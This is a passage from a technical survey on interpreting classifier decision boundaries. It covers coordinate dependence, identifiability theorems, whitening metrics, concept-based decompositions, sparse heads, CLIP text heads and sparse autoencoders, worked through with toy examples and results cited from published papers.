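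A different matrix can change which class is nearest. Stretching the direction (1, −1, 0) tenfold changes the photograph's features to (12, −8, 4), the cat weights to (1.55, 1.45, 0) and the dog weights to (1.45, 1.55, 0), and leaves the truck weights unchanged. The logits for cat, dog and truck are still 7, 5 and −8. But the dog boundary is now 14.1 units away and the truck boundary only 3.03, so the shortest step that changes the decision leads to truck, although dog still has the second-highest logit.

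| Quantity | Rotating the axes | Rescaling single features | Any invertible matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margins, probabilities, decisions | same | same | same |
| Invisible subspace | same | same | same |
| Where a given segment crosses a boundary | same | same | same |
| Distances, angles, boundary point | same | change | change |
| Coordinate shares | change | change | change |
| Products n_k (h_k − r_k) from a fixed reference point r | change | same | change |

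"Same" means that the new coordinates describe the same thing. The last row is a reason to use the previous section's fixed reference point instead of the boundary point. If the reference is the midpoint between the cat and dog averages, the photograph's first two features each contribute 1 before and after the tenfold rescaling. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that one lies along the normal, would still assign the whole margin of 2 to a single feature.

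The invisible subspace doesn't depend on the coordinates, but the visible part h_vis does. If one adds the first feature to the third, the weights can stay the same because the head doesn't use the third feature. The visible part of the photograph is still (3, 1, 0) in the new coordinates, but this vector is (3, 1, −3) in the old ones. The two visible parts differ only along an invisible direction, so they have the same margins.

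### What identical outputs determine

Under certain conditions, an invertible matrix is the only freedom that identical outputs leave. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this from the boundary normals. Suppose two networks give the same probabilities for every input. Their margins must then be equal too, which without biases means that

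(w_i − w_j) · h = (w′_i − w′_j) · h′

If we choose d pairs of classes whose normals are linearly independent in both networks, and stack the normals as the rows of matrices N and N′, then Nh = N′h′. Therefore h′ = N′⁻¹Nh, where the matrix N′⁻¹N is the same for every input.

The theorem's diversity condition is that such pairs exist. A classifier can meet it only if it has at least d + 1 classes. The model with 768 features and 20 newsgroup topics has far too few classes, and the toy head also fails the condition because its normals span only two of its three dimensions. The toy head's third feature could be any function of the photograph, even a highly nonlinear one, without affecting the outputs. Language models usually have enough classes, because they have far more tokens than features.

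*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) reaches the same conclusion assuming equal logits. Its theorem requires the feature vectors to span the whole space and both weight matrices to have rank d. If only the softmax probabilities are equal, the weights can also differ by a vector common to all classes. If the head has biases, the features can also differ by a fixed shift.

Lee and Kondor use this freedom to decide which probes are suitable for claims about a representation. If a probe reads a property from h, another probe in the same family should read it from Ah. They prove that the only families of continuous functions that meet this requirement with finitely many adjustable coefficients are the polynomials up to a fixed degree, and linear probes are the simplest useful case.

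One experiment fitted two probes to an artificial quantity that depends on products of 64 features. One probe was a full quadratic polynomial, and the other used only the 50 most useful terms. Under 20 random changes of coordinates, converting the full polynomial by formula reproduced its scores to within 1.14 × 10⁻¹¹. The sparse probe, restricted to the same 50 terms in the new coordinates, fell to an R² of −18.3, far worse than always predicting the mean. A finding that only a few features matter can therefore fail to hold in an equivalent set of coordinates.

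A property that a linear probe can read does not have this problem. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an "all-or-none" theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

Roeder and colleagues measured how close real networks come to a linear relation using the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if one set of feature vectors is a linear transformation of the other and 0 if the two are uncorrelated. In a simulation with 18 classes and two features, where the theorem's conditions held by construction, the correlation between two separately trained networks came close to 1 after about 4,000 training steps. For networks that learned to match patches of CIFAR-10 images, the correlation rose with more training, more data and larger networks. Among four sizes of GPT-2, the last feature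 layers were more strongly correlated than three earlier layers.

Lee and Kondor moved probes between language models in a similar way. They trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B and used unlabelled texts to fit a linear map to Mistral-7B, using only the directions that affected at least one probe's output. On five properties, the AUROC on Mistral ranged from 0.67 for attempts to bypass a model's safety rules to 0.97 for sentiment. With a randomly initialised network, the AUROC stayed near chance on four of the five properties. So a change of coordinates accounts for much, but not all, of the difference between these two models.

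### Models that agree only approximately

Separately trained networks almost never have identical outputs, and nearly identical probabilities are not enough for the theorem's conclusion. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose probabilities are almost the same but whose features no linear map can match. In the first model, the features of each class cluster around its weight vector, which has length ρ. The second model permutes the clusters and weight vectors together, so that each class has different neighbours. As ρ grows, both models give nearly all the probability to the same class, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them approaches zero. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the canonical correlation stayed at about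 0.001. This is possible because the divergence gives almost no weight to margins between improbable classes, which help determine how the classes lie relative to each other.

The same paper reports a milder case from real training. Of two ResNet18 networks with two features each, one placed the truck images of CIFAR-10 between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but their canonical correlation was only 0.55. Networks can therefore perform almost equally well and still arrange the classes differently. The pair is weaker evidence about networks that assign nearly equal probabilities, because the divergence between these two was above 1.1.

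Closeness in logits gives a real guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) define D² as the average squared distance between the centred logits of two models, and prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (d μ)

where μ is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the logits' covariance matrix. Lee and Kondor prove a related bound, in which the best linear map between the features has a root-mean-square error of at most D divided by the smallest singular value of a weight matrix. Both guarantees weaken when the logits hardly vary in some direction that the features can take.

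A small divergence also limits D if at least one of the models gives every class a probability of at least some τ, but the limit is loose. Even when both models do so, D² is guaranteed only to be at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. For τ = 0.001 this factor is about 190,000, so a divergence of 0.01 guarantees only that D² is below about 1,900.

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, and it matters whether those outputs are logits or probabilities. On CIFAR-100, students that matched the teacher's probabilities reached 48.0 per cent accuracy and a canonical correlation with the teacher of 0.52, while students trained on the squared logit distance reached 49.3 per cent and 0.76. On artificial bird images, linear probes could recover attributes such as crest colour from the students trained on logits, but did little better than chance on those trained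 on probabilities. A boundary analysis of one network may therefore not apply to another of equal accuracy, even after the best change of coordinates.

### What training adds

The objection so far concerns outputs, but training may produce some of the equivalent coordinates more readily than others. Beggas shows how wide the choice is and gives one rule for making it. Let H be a matrix whose rows are typical feature vectors, one per class, and let W be the matrix of class weight vectors. Suppose the logits HWᵀ are symmetric across classes, with the value a(1 − 1/K) for the correct class and −a/K for every other class. A simplex frame with an aligned head produces these logits, but so do many other arrangements.

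| Class | Feature vector | Weight vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1.41, 0.20) | (0.35, 0.82) |
| 2 | (−1.41, 0.20) | (−0.35, 0.82) |
| 3 | (0, −0.41) | (0, −1.63) |

In Beggas's three-class example with a = 1, each class's features produce a logit of 0.67 for that class and −0.33 for the other two, exactly as in a simplex frame. But the angles between the feature vectors are 164, 98 and 98 degrees instead of 120 each, and the first weight vector points 58 degrees away from its class's features. The same outputs can therefore occur without evenly spaced features or weights aligned with the class averages.

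The rule is to make the features and weights as small as possible. Writing |H|² for the sum of the squared entries of H, one finds that

½(|H|² + |W|²) = a(K − 1) + ½|H − W|²

because the logits fix the cross term. The total is smallest exactly when H = W, which gives an aligned simplex frame. It is 4.25 for the arrangement in the table, and the minimum is 2. In the toy training set, such a penalty would rule out the tenfold rescaling, which raises the summed squares of the first feature and its weights from 61 to about 5,200.

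Ordinary weight decay penalises weights but not features. It still discourages such rescaling, because the layer before the head usually needs larger weights to produce larger features. But it balances the head's weights against that layer's weights rather than against the features, so H need not equal W. Beggas also cautions that the theorem does not predict balanced factors in an arbitrary nonlinear network.

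Normalisation layers, which bring features to a standard length or variance, also restrict the choice. Many of them then multiply each feature by a learned factor, which again allows single features to be rescaled. A rectifier at the end of the extractor rules out most rotations, because they would make some features negative, but it still allows positive rescaling.

The coordinates also affect how a network learns. If one feature becomes ten times larger and its weights ten times smaller, plain gradient descent takes steps ten times larger in those weights, and each step changes the logits a hundred times as much through that feature. The rescaled network gives the same answers as the original but would learn differently from the next example. According to Nielsen and colleagues (2025), Kornblith and colleagues argue on such grounds that a comparison of representations should ignore rotations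 but not every linear map. Dividing by the ordinary length |h − μ| helped the detectors in the previous section recognise unfamiliar images, which supports the idea that trained coordinates carry information.

These points justify using ordinary distances for questions about training, or about noise that affects all features equally, but the outputs still don't determine those distances. Even a penalty that fixed every length and angle would allow rotations of the feature space, so the coordinate shares would remain arbitrary.

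### Choosing a metric on purpose

Instead of accepting the trained coordinates, one can choose a metric, a rule for measuring the length of a step in feature space. A positive definite matrix G assigns the length √(vᵀGv) to a step v. For a boundary with normal n and a margin m, the nearest point and its distance are then

p = h − m G⁻¹n / (nᵀG⁻¹n)

distance = |m| / √(nᵀG⁻¹n)

Setting G to the identity matrix gives the formulas of the earlier sections. A diagonal G with entries 100, 1 and 1 has the same effect as multiplying the first feature by 10. A G derived from the data or the head changes along with the coordinates, so the boundary point stays the same.

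Whitening the features is one such choice. It takes G = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features over a set of inputs, so that the features vary equally in all directions. The term nᵀΣn is the variance of the margin, and the distance becomes

distance = |m| / (standard deviation of the margin over the inputs)

One can compute this from the logits alone. The boundary point becomes h − mΣn/(nᵀΣn), which requires no matrix inverse and works even when some features never vary. From h, this point lies along the direction in which the features tend to change with the margin.

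The result of whitening depends on which inputs are used. Over the six toy training photographs, the cat–truck margin ranges from −28 to 15, so the photograph's value of 15 is less than one standard deviation. The cat–dog margin ranges only from −2 to 2, so whitening over all classes makes truck the nearest class. Whitening over cat photographs alone would measure the photograph's distance from the boundary relative to the usual variation among cats. In the toy set, however, all cats have the same margins, so this variation is zero and the distance would be infinite. Full neural collapse has the same effect on training data, so whitening over a single class requires held-out inputs.

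For language models, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a metric based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if either can vary without the other, as with a word's language and the gender it refers to. Their metric, called a causal inner product, makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the choice of metric as a matrix A applied to the output vectors, with A⁻ᵀ applied to the features. This is the freedom described at the start of this section.

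Their practical version whitens the output vectors with their own covariance matrix over the vocabulary, Cov(w), as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains. In feature space, this gives a step v the length √(vᵀCov(w)v), which is the standard deviation, across all tokens, of the logit changes that the step produces. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tries both this length and ordinary length. For classifiers, Beggas measures a step by the length of the change in the centred logits, which gives the same metric up to a factor of K.

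For a head with few classes, this metric gives no information beyond the margin. When the normals span K − 1 dimensions, the features can produce any combination of margins. The smallest change that makes two classes tie lowers one logit and raises the other by m/2 each, so in Beggas's version the distance is |m|/√2 for every pair. When there are more classes than the features can control independently, the distance also depends on how the other logits must change.

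The photograph's distances under several metrics are:

| Metric | To dog boundary | To truck boundary | Nearest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original coordinates | 1.41 | 3.00 | dog |
| First feature multiplied by 10 | 1.99 | 4.96 | dog |
| Each feature divided by its standard deviation | 0.48 | 1.02 | dog |
| Whitened features, all six photographs | 1.22 | 0.76 | truck |
| Change in centred logits | 1.41 | 10.6 | dog |

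The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

### Right angles that appear by default

Whitening the class weights can also create the geometry that a researcher hopes to find. Whenever the normals of K classes span K − 1 dimensions, whitening turns the centred class weight vectors into an exact simplex frame, whatever their original arrangement. In the toy head, the centred cat and dog vectors have a cosine of 0.69 before whitening, but whitening removes this similarity and gives all three pairs a cosine of −0.5.

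A similar concern applies to language models, though the effect is not exact because they have more tokens than features. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues (2025) predict that the vector from a broad concept to a narrower one, such as from animal to mammal, is perpendicular to the broad concept's own vector. They also predict that sets of categories form simplices and related shapes. They tested the theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

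In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the analysis with categories that should not produce right angles and simplices. One set consisted of random objects, with toaster, penguin and submarine in the same category. These categories produced the same geometry as the animal categories did. The animal categories also produced it when an untrained random matrix replaced the model's output vectors. Words for joy were spread around zero along the sadness direction, although one would expect opposites to have negative values.

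Golechha and colleagues attribute this to the number of dimensions. Whitening pushes the output vectors towards being perpendicular, and even random vectors in d dimensions have cosines of only about 1/√d, so we should expect cosines near zero even if the model doesn't represent the concepts. This also weakens tests such as those in *When Language Representations Interact*, which treats near-zero cosines as a sign that two concepts are separable. Cosines clearly different from zero are more informative.

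Despite this criticism, not all hierarchical structure is an artefact of whitening. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) analysed Gemma 2B with and without whitening and reached similar conclusions. It traces the structure to word co-occurrence statistics, and finds that these can also produce the right angles without any special mechanism for hierarchies.

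### Which metric to report

A practitioner should report the margin first, because it requires no metric, and name the class with the second-highest logit as the closest competitor. If a distance is also needed, a good default is the whitened distance, which is the margin divided by its standard deviation over held-out inputs of the predicted class, reported with the number of those inputs. No invertible change of coordinates affects it. Ordinary distance is better when the question is about the trained coordinates themselves, such as how much noise the decision can withstand if every feature receives the same amount.

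*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that claims about linear structure differ in which representations count as the same. A report on a boundary projection should therefore state whether its result should hold after the features are rescaled, rotated or multiplied by any invertible matrix.

To check how much the result depends on the coordinates, one recomputes the boundary point and nearest class using the original features, features divided by their standard deviations, and fully whitened features. If the nearest class changes, as it does for the toy photograph, the report should give every result or make no claim about which class is nearest. People often add a small multiple of the identity matrix to a nearly singular covariance matrix before inverting it. This makes the result depend on the coordinates again, so the check should also vary the size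 of that multiple.

Claims about individual features require a fixed reference point and a reason to trust the axes, such as a rectifier. Claims about angles require comparisons, under the same whitening, with randomly composed categories and with an untrained head of the same size. If a claim is about the task rather than one network, it must also hold in a second network trained from a different random initialization.

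## Describing a boundary direction in human concepts

In ResNet-50, the boundary normal between two ImageNet classes is a list of 2,048 numbers, which alone don't show whether the direction represents whiskers, a leash or the colour of the grass. Researchers can describe the direction in words by writing the weights as a sum of directions with known meanings, or by splitting the feature vector into such directions and calculating how much each one contributes to the margin. They can also replace the classification head with one that is easier to interpret.

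### Writing weights as a sum of concepts

To obtain a concept vector for stripes, a researcher collects images with and without stripes, trains a linear classifier to separate their feature vectors, and uses the classifier's weights as the concept vector. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) review this technique in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, along with the TCAV score built on it, which is the share of a class's images whose logit rises when h moves slightly along the concept vector q. At the last layer, a small step along q changes the logit in proportion to w_k · q, which is the same for every image, so the score is always 0 or 1 and gives little information.

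Interpretable basis decomposition keeps the sizes as well as the signs. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, write the class weight vector as

w_k = s_1 q_1 + … + s_n q_n + r

where the q's are concept vectors of length 1, the coefficients s are positive and r is the remainder. Taking the dot product with h divides the logit in the same way:

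z_k = s_1 (q_1 · h) + … + s_n (q_n · h) + r · h + b_k

The decomposition is exact because the remainder contains whatever the concepts don't cover. Zhou and colleagues require positive coefficients because people find "minus a sofa" hard to interpret. They learned their 660 concepts, which are objects and parts of objects, from 30,000 images in which people had outlined them.

A greedy procedure selects the concepts one at a time. At each step, it tries adding each candidate to the list, refits all the coefficients by nonnegative least squares, and keeps the candidate that leaves the shortest remainder.

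Suppose the toy head has three concept vectors: fur (1, 1, 0), whiskers (1, 0, 0) and long snout (0, 1, 0). (Scaling fur to length 1 would only change its coefficient.) Fitting the cat vector (2, 1, 0) with a single concept leaves a remainder of length 0.71 for fur, 1 for whiskers and 2 for long snout, so the procedure starts with fur. Adding whiskers reduces the remainder to zero, giving cat = fur + whiskers. Similarly, dog = fur + long snout.

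Real decompositions are much less complete. For one photograph that a network classified as a topiary garden, the concept "hedge" supplied 21 per cent of the score, "palm" 8 per cent, and the unexplained remainder 46 per cent. The remainder averaged 65.9 per cent across the explanations for a ResNet50 trained on scenes. Zhou and colleagues add that even a very large dictionary of concepts might not bring it to zero, because a network may rely on visual features that have no name.

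### From one class to a boundary

Subtracting the two toy decompositions gives the boundary normal:

w_cat − w_dog = (fur + whiskers) − (fur + snout) = whiskers − snout

For the photograph with h = (3, 1, 4), fur adds 4 to both logits, whiskers add 3 to the cat logit, and snout adds 1 to the dog logit. An explanation of the cat class alone would list fur first, although fur contributes nothing to the margin of 3 − 1 = 2.

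Subtracting one class's weight vector from another's removes any component that all the class weight vectors share. To describe a single class, one has to remove that component first by centring the weights.

However, remainders need not cancel. Suppose fur is the only concept in the dictionary. The best fit for both cat and dog is then 1.5 times fur, with remainders of (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0). Each remainder is only 32 per cent as long as its class weight vector, but the fur terms cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other, so the normal (1, −1, 0) consists entirely of remainder. This is most likely with similar classes, because their weight vectors have the most in common. The figure to report for a boundary is therefore |r_i − r_j| / |w_i − w_j|, which for similar scenes could be well above the single-class average of 65.9 per cent.

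A small remainder does not prove that the description is good. With d features, any d linearly independent directions can reproduce every normal exactly if negative coefficients are allowed, regardless of what the directions are called. A useful baseline is to run the same greedy search over an equal number of random vectors and measure how much shorter the remainder is with the real concepts.

### Dividing the margin among extracted concepts

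Contrastive concept importance starts from the features instead of the weights, and it needs no list of concepts in advance. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, take the feature vectors of images or image crops from one class and apply non-negative matrix factorisation. This finds a small set of directions v_1, …, v_r such that each feature vector is approximately a sum of them:

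h ≈ u_1 v_1 + … + u_r v_r

The coefficients and the entries of the directions are all zero or positive. Visser and colleagues use ten directions per class and show the crops that best match each one, so a person can see what it might represent. For a new image, they keep the directions fixed and fit only the coefficients u.

They then attribute the margin to the coefficients with integrated gradients. This method follows a straight path from u = 0, where no concept is present, to the image's own coefficients. It multiplies each u_i by the average rate at which the margin changes with that coefficient along the path. When only a linear head follows, the rate is constant and the formula becomes

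importance_i = u_i (w_a − w_b) · v_i

where a is the target class and b the alternative. A positive value means that the concept favours the target. Applying the formula to each class weight vector separately shows how the concept affects each logit.

The photograph's feature vector (3, 1, 4), for example, is the sum of 1 × (1, 1, 0), 2 × (1, 0, 0) and 4 × (0, 0, 1). If these directions represent fur, whiskers and background, the contributions are:

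| Concept | Coefficient | Cat logit | Dog logit | Cat–dog margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fur | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Whiskers | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Background | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Whiskers also raise the dog logit, but less than the cat logit. The background has the largest coefficient but no effect on any logit, because it lies in the invisible subspace. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) warn that methods that look only for patterns in the features can extract such directions, and therefore search for subspaces that contribute as much as possible to the output.

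Visser and colleagues tested their method on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Their main example is beagle versus English foxhound, which the network often confuses. One of the ten beagle concepts strongly favoured foxhound, although it would count as evidence for beagle in a standard ranking for the beagle class. Another concept ranked high for beagles in general but mattered much less for this pair, because it raised both logits. More of the same ten concepts clearly favoured beagle when the alternative was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often. The network has fewer concepts that separate beagles from foxhounds, which may help explain the confusion.

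The rankings were tested against the network's behaviour by deleting the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 class pairs and measuring the change in the margin. These deletions moved the margin in the predicted direction more than deleting random concepts did. The advantage over the standard single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the alternative class. This is expected, because a concept that favours the target over a rival will often be important for the target anyway.

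A further test asked whether the top two concepts concern the pair itself or only a broader category. For 12 target classes, Visser and colleagues intervened on these concepts and computed

specificity = change in pair margin / (change in pair margin + change in group margin)

where the group margin compares, for instance, all dogs with all other classes. For beagle and foxhound, specificity was low at the level of dogs and carnivores, so even the most contrastive concepts were partly evidence of a dog in general. Specificity tended to rise as the alternative class became more distant or the group broader, and this pattern held across the 12 sweeps.

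These results come from one network, and the factorisation loses information, so Visser and colleagues trust the order and sign of the scores more than their size. The concepts come only from the target class, so a feature that foxhounds have and beagles lack may not be among the ten beagle directions. Swapping the target and alternative classes is a sensible check.

### Heads with few features

Instead of explaining a head with thousands of weights per class, one can fit a head that has only a few. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the trained features and fit a new head with the elastic net, which adds this penalty to the training loss:

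λ [ (1 − α)/2 × (sum of squared weights) + α × (sum of absolute weights) ]

The absolute values push many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer nonzero weights. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class, out of 2,048, were enough to keep most of the accuracy.

In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) go further and give each class an average of five features from a shared pool of only 50. The normal to the boundary between a typical pair of classes then has at most about ten non-zero entries. They select the features and the sparse head with Wong and colleagues' solver, then retrain the rest of the network so that the features adapt to the head. An additional loss encourages the features to respond to different parts of the image. Without retraining, a head limited to five features per class reached only 58.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, even when it could use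 any of the 2,048 features.

| Readable head | Dataset | Accuracy, dense head | Accuracy, readable head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wong and colleagues | ImageNet | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Wong and colleagues | Ten kinds of scene | 83.3% | 77.4% |
| Wong and colleagues | Film reviews | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Norrenbrock and colleagues | ImageNet | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Norrenbrock and colleagues | 200 bird species | 86.6% | 84.0% |
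| Norrenbrock and colleagues | Aircraft models | 90.0% | 90.1% |

The largest weights of an ordinary dense head describe its decisions less completely than those of a sparse head. When Wong and colleagues restricted the dense ImageNet head to its ten largest weights per class, accuracy fell from 74.0 to 58.5 per cent, and using only the remaining weights gave 55.2 per cent. The sparse head's accuracy was 69.8 per cent with only its top ten features and 10.8 per cent without them. On film reviews, the dense head did little better than guessing when restricted to its top five features.

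People could also predict the sparse head's behaviour better than the dense head's. Annotators saw pictures of five features that a head used for an unnamed class, along with the features' weights, and chose which of three images the network would score highest for that class. They chose correctly 63 per cent of the time for the sparse head and 36 per cent for the dense one, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

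Sparse heads have helped researchers find errors at a decision boundary. Wong and colleagues examined a comment filter that its developers had trained not to treat mentions of identity groups as toxic. Identity words made up 43 per cent of the words associated with its features for non-toxic comments, which suggested that these words now made the filter more likely to classify a comment as non-toxic. Adding "christianity" to a few clearly toxic comments did lower their toxicity scores, for example from 0.52 to 0.49, just enough to change the decision.

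A sparse head explains its own decisions, which can differ from those of the original head. Its sparsity also depends on the axes of the feature space, because a rotation would spread each weight over many features. Someone still has to find out what each feature represents.

### Heads made from text

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder map pictures and captions into one shared space. To build a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and uses its feature vector t_k, scaled to length 1, as the class weight vector. The normal to the boundary between cat and dog is then t_cat − t_dog. Since there are no biases and all the weight vectors have the same length, the classifier always picks the class whose caption is nearest to the image in the shared space.

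Knowing the captions is not the same as knowing which visual properties separate the classes. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, therefore route the comparison through thousands of named concepts. Each concept j has a direction a_j, which starts as the text embedding of a phrase such as "has feathers". In their model, the concept contributes

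(h · a_j) × ((t_cat − t_dog) · a_j)

to the cat–dog margin, and these contributions add up to the whole margin. Training balances two aims: keeping each a_j close to its phrase, and keeping the class probabilities close to CLIP's.

On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy averaged over classes seen and unseen in training fell from 69.3 to 68.2 per cent. On all 1,000 classes, accuracy fell by about five percentage points. An earlier method, SpLiCE, which rebuilds each embedding from a few concept vectors, reached 38.9 per cent on the 100 classes. Ozdemir and colleagues call their explanations faithful by construction, which is true of the modified model but only approximately true of CLIP.

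The two aims also conflict. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave much more weight to matching CLIP's probabilities, accuracy rose to CLIP's level, but unrelated concepts began to appear in the explanations because the directions had moved away from the phrases that named them. High agreement with the original model therefore doesn't guarantee that the phrases still describe the directions correctly.

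Similar problems arise when training adjusts the captions themselves, because the written words no longer fully describe the weights. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) compares class embeddings before and after this training by writing both as sums of named concepts, but it does not check the result with an intervention.

Even with unmodified captions, the model may associate the words with something other than their intended meaning. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found over 220 cases in which CLIP gave a high score to images outside the class because of an ambiguous word ("crane" the bird or the machine), a compound such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the picture or a misleading background. Text heads handled misleading correlations better than linear heads trained on the same image embeddings, but did worse on ambiguous words and writing in images.

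Text can also predict the weights of classifiers that never used text in training. Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, collect the text embeddings of the known classes as the columns of a matrix Z and their class weight vectors as the columns of W, then compute the linear map

P = W Zᵀ (Z Zᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Multiplying P by the text embedding of a new class gives a weight vector for that class without any images. Multiplying P by the difference between the embeddings of two class descriptions gives a predicted normal to the boundary between those classes.

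Heyden and colleagues tested 11 classifiers with four text encoders. Most combinations reached 60 to 80 per cent accuracy on new animal classes, so the map captures something general about the relation between words and weights. The map also reproduced the classifiers' accuracy on known classes almost exactly, but this is weak evidence because there are far fewer known classes than text dimensions, so a linear map could fit almost any pairing of texts and weights. On new bird species, accuracy was only 22 to 36 per cent. Descriptions are thus least reliable for closely related classes, whose boundaries are hardest to put into words.

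Part of this failure is predictable from the text alone, because P sends to zero any part of a description that lies outside the span of the known classes' descriptions. Among the new animals, the blue whale had the largest such part, measured by its length on a scale from 0 to 1, and its predicted weights were also the furthest from those of a retrained classifier. If two descriptions differ only in this part, the predicted normal is zero.

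### Dictionaries from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each feature vector from only a few of them. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one with 32,000 directions on the features of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Using eight directions per image patch, it reproduced over 88 per cent of the features' variance. For a linear head on DINOv2, they measure the importance of direction d_i for class k as its average activation times w_k · d_i. Replacing w_k with w_a − w_b gives its importance for the boundary between classes a and b. This is the average of Visser and colleagues' formula, with one dictionary for all classes.

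*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) names each direction with the word whose CLIP embedding is most similar to it, then ranks the directions by their dot product with the weights of a linear classifier for face photographs. The classifier has two classes, so its weight vector is normal to the decision boundary.

Ranking by the dot product alone ignores whether a direction is active in a given image. In Dreyer and colleagues' tests on CLIP, zeroing directions in order of their estimated contribution to each image lowered the class score faster than zeroing them in order of their alignment with the caption.

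A name based on where a direction is active can be badly wrong. Fel and colleagues found that ImageNet classification relies on "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active across an image except on the object itself. Judged only by the highlighted patches, such a concept would be called background, although it depends on the object being present. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trace activations back to the patches that cause them, and find that these often differ from the most active patches. One feature that seemed to represent an open mouth was active only when eyes and a nose were also present, so "roaring face" was a better label.

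Some directions have no single meaning. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) suppressed selected directions in an aircraft classifier and measured the effect on logits and margins. Several of these directions matched recognisable parts of aircraft, but others mixed unrelated patterns.

Different random seeds also produce substantially different dictionaries, according to evidence cited in *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026). Fel and colleagues reduce this instability by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Stępień and colleagues instead use the class labels during training, so that the autoencoder also learns a table of which directions are used for which classes. Such a table separates directions shared by cats and dogs from those specific to one of them. On ImageNet, it agreed closely with a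 table estimated afterwards from held-out images. But the labels influenced the dictionary, so this agreement is not evidence that an existing head used the same directions.

### When the words do not fit the direction

Correlated concepts allow several exact descriptions of one normal. In the toy example, the fur vector is the sum of the whiskers and snout vectors, so dog = fur + snout can also be written as whiskers + 2 snout. Subtracting this version from cat = fur + whiskers gives

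w_cat − w_dog = fur − 2 snout

Now fur adds 4 to the photograph's margin and snout subtracts 2, so fur appears to be the main evidence for cat, although it cancelled out in the earlier description. Both descriptions have a remainder of zero. One can detect this problem by retraining the concept vectors on different images, or dropping one concept, and then refitting. If the coefficients change a lot while the remainder stays the same, the data give no reason to prefer any one description.

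A missing concept can go unnoticed when the listed concepts all look relevant. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score for this:

completeness = (best accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

The concept scores are the dot products of h with the concept vectors, and a flexible classifier estimates the best accuracy they allow. On the toy training set, the fur score is 4 for every cat and dog and −8 for every truck. With fur alone, one can identify trucks but must guess between cat and dog, so accuracy is two thirds and completeness is 0.5. For the cat–dog pair alone, completeness is zero. Because a concept set that seems adequate for the whole classifier can be useless for one boundary, it is worth computing completeness for each pair of interest. High completeness means little when there are as many independent concepts as features, since the concept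 scores then determine h completely.

People may also accept a label that the model does not follow. Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare explanations of the same prediction, with 200 ratings for each comparison. On average, the workers found concept decompositions more reasonable than heatmaps. But an accurate explanation can look unreasonable when the network is at fault. In one example from the study, an airplane concept contributed to a network's correct prediction of a crosswalk, and a rater who expects sensible reasons would give that explanation a lower rating.

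A better test is to ask people to predict what a network does, as Wong and colleagues did. Yeh and colleagues report another such test, in which 50 people had to say whether a network relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed below it. When shown heatmaps, 52 per cent answered correctly, compared with almost everyone when shown TCAV scores. But the researchers had built the networks to rely on one or the other and supplied both concepts, so the study shows that people understand concept scores, not that the method would discover an unexpected concept.

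Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) make the tension between plausible and accurate labels explicit in *From Weights to Concepts*. They describe each direction inside CLIP with several phrases, chosen by a greedy procedure like that of Zhou and colleagues, because the single nearest phrase can reduce "red apple" to "red" or "apple". Their version scores phrases higher if they resemble those already chosen. This makes the lists easier to read, but a list's coherence can't then count as evidence that the description is right, because the search partly produces it.

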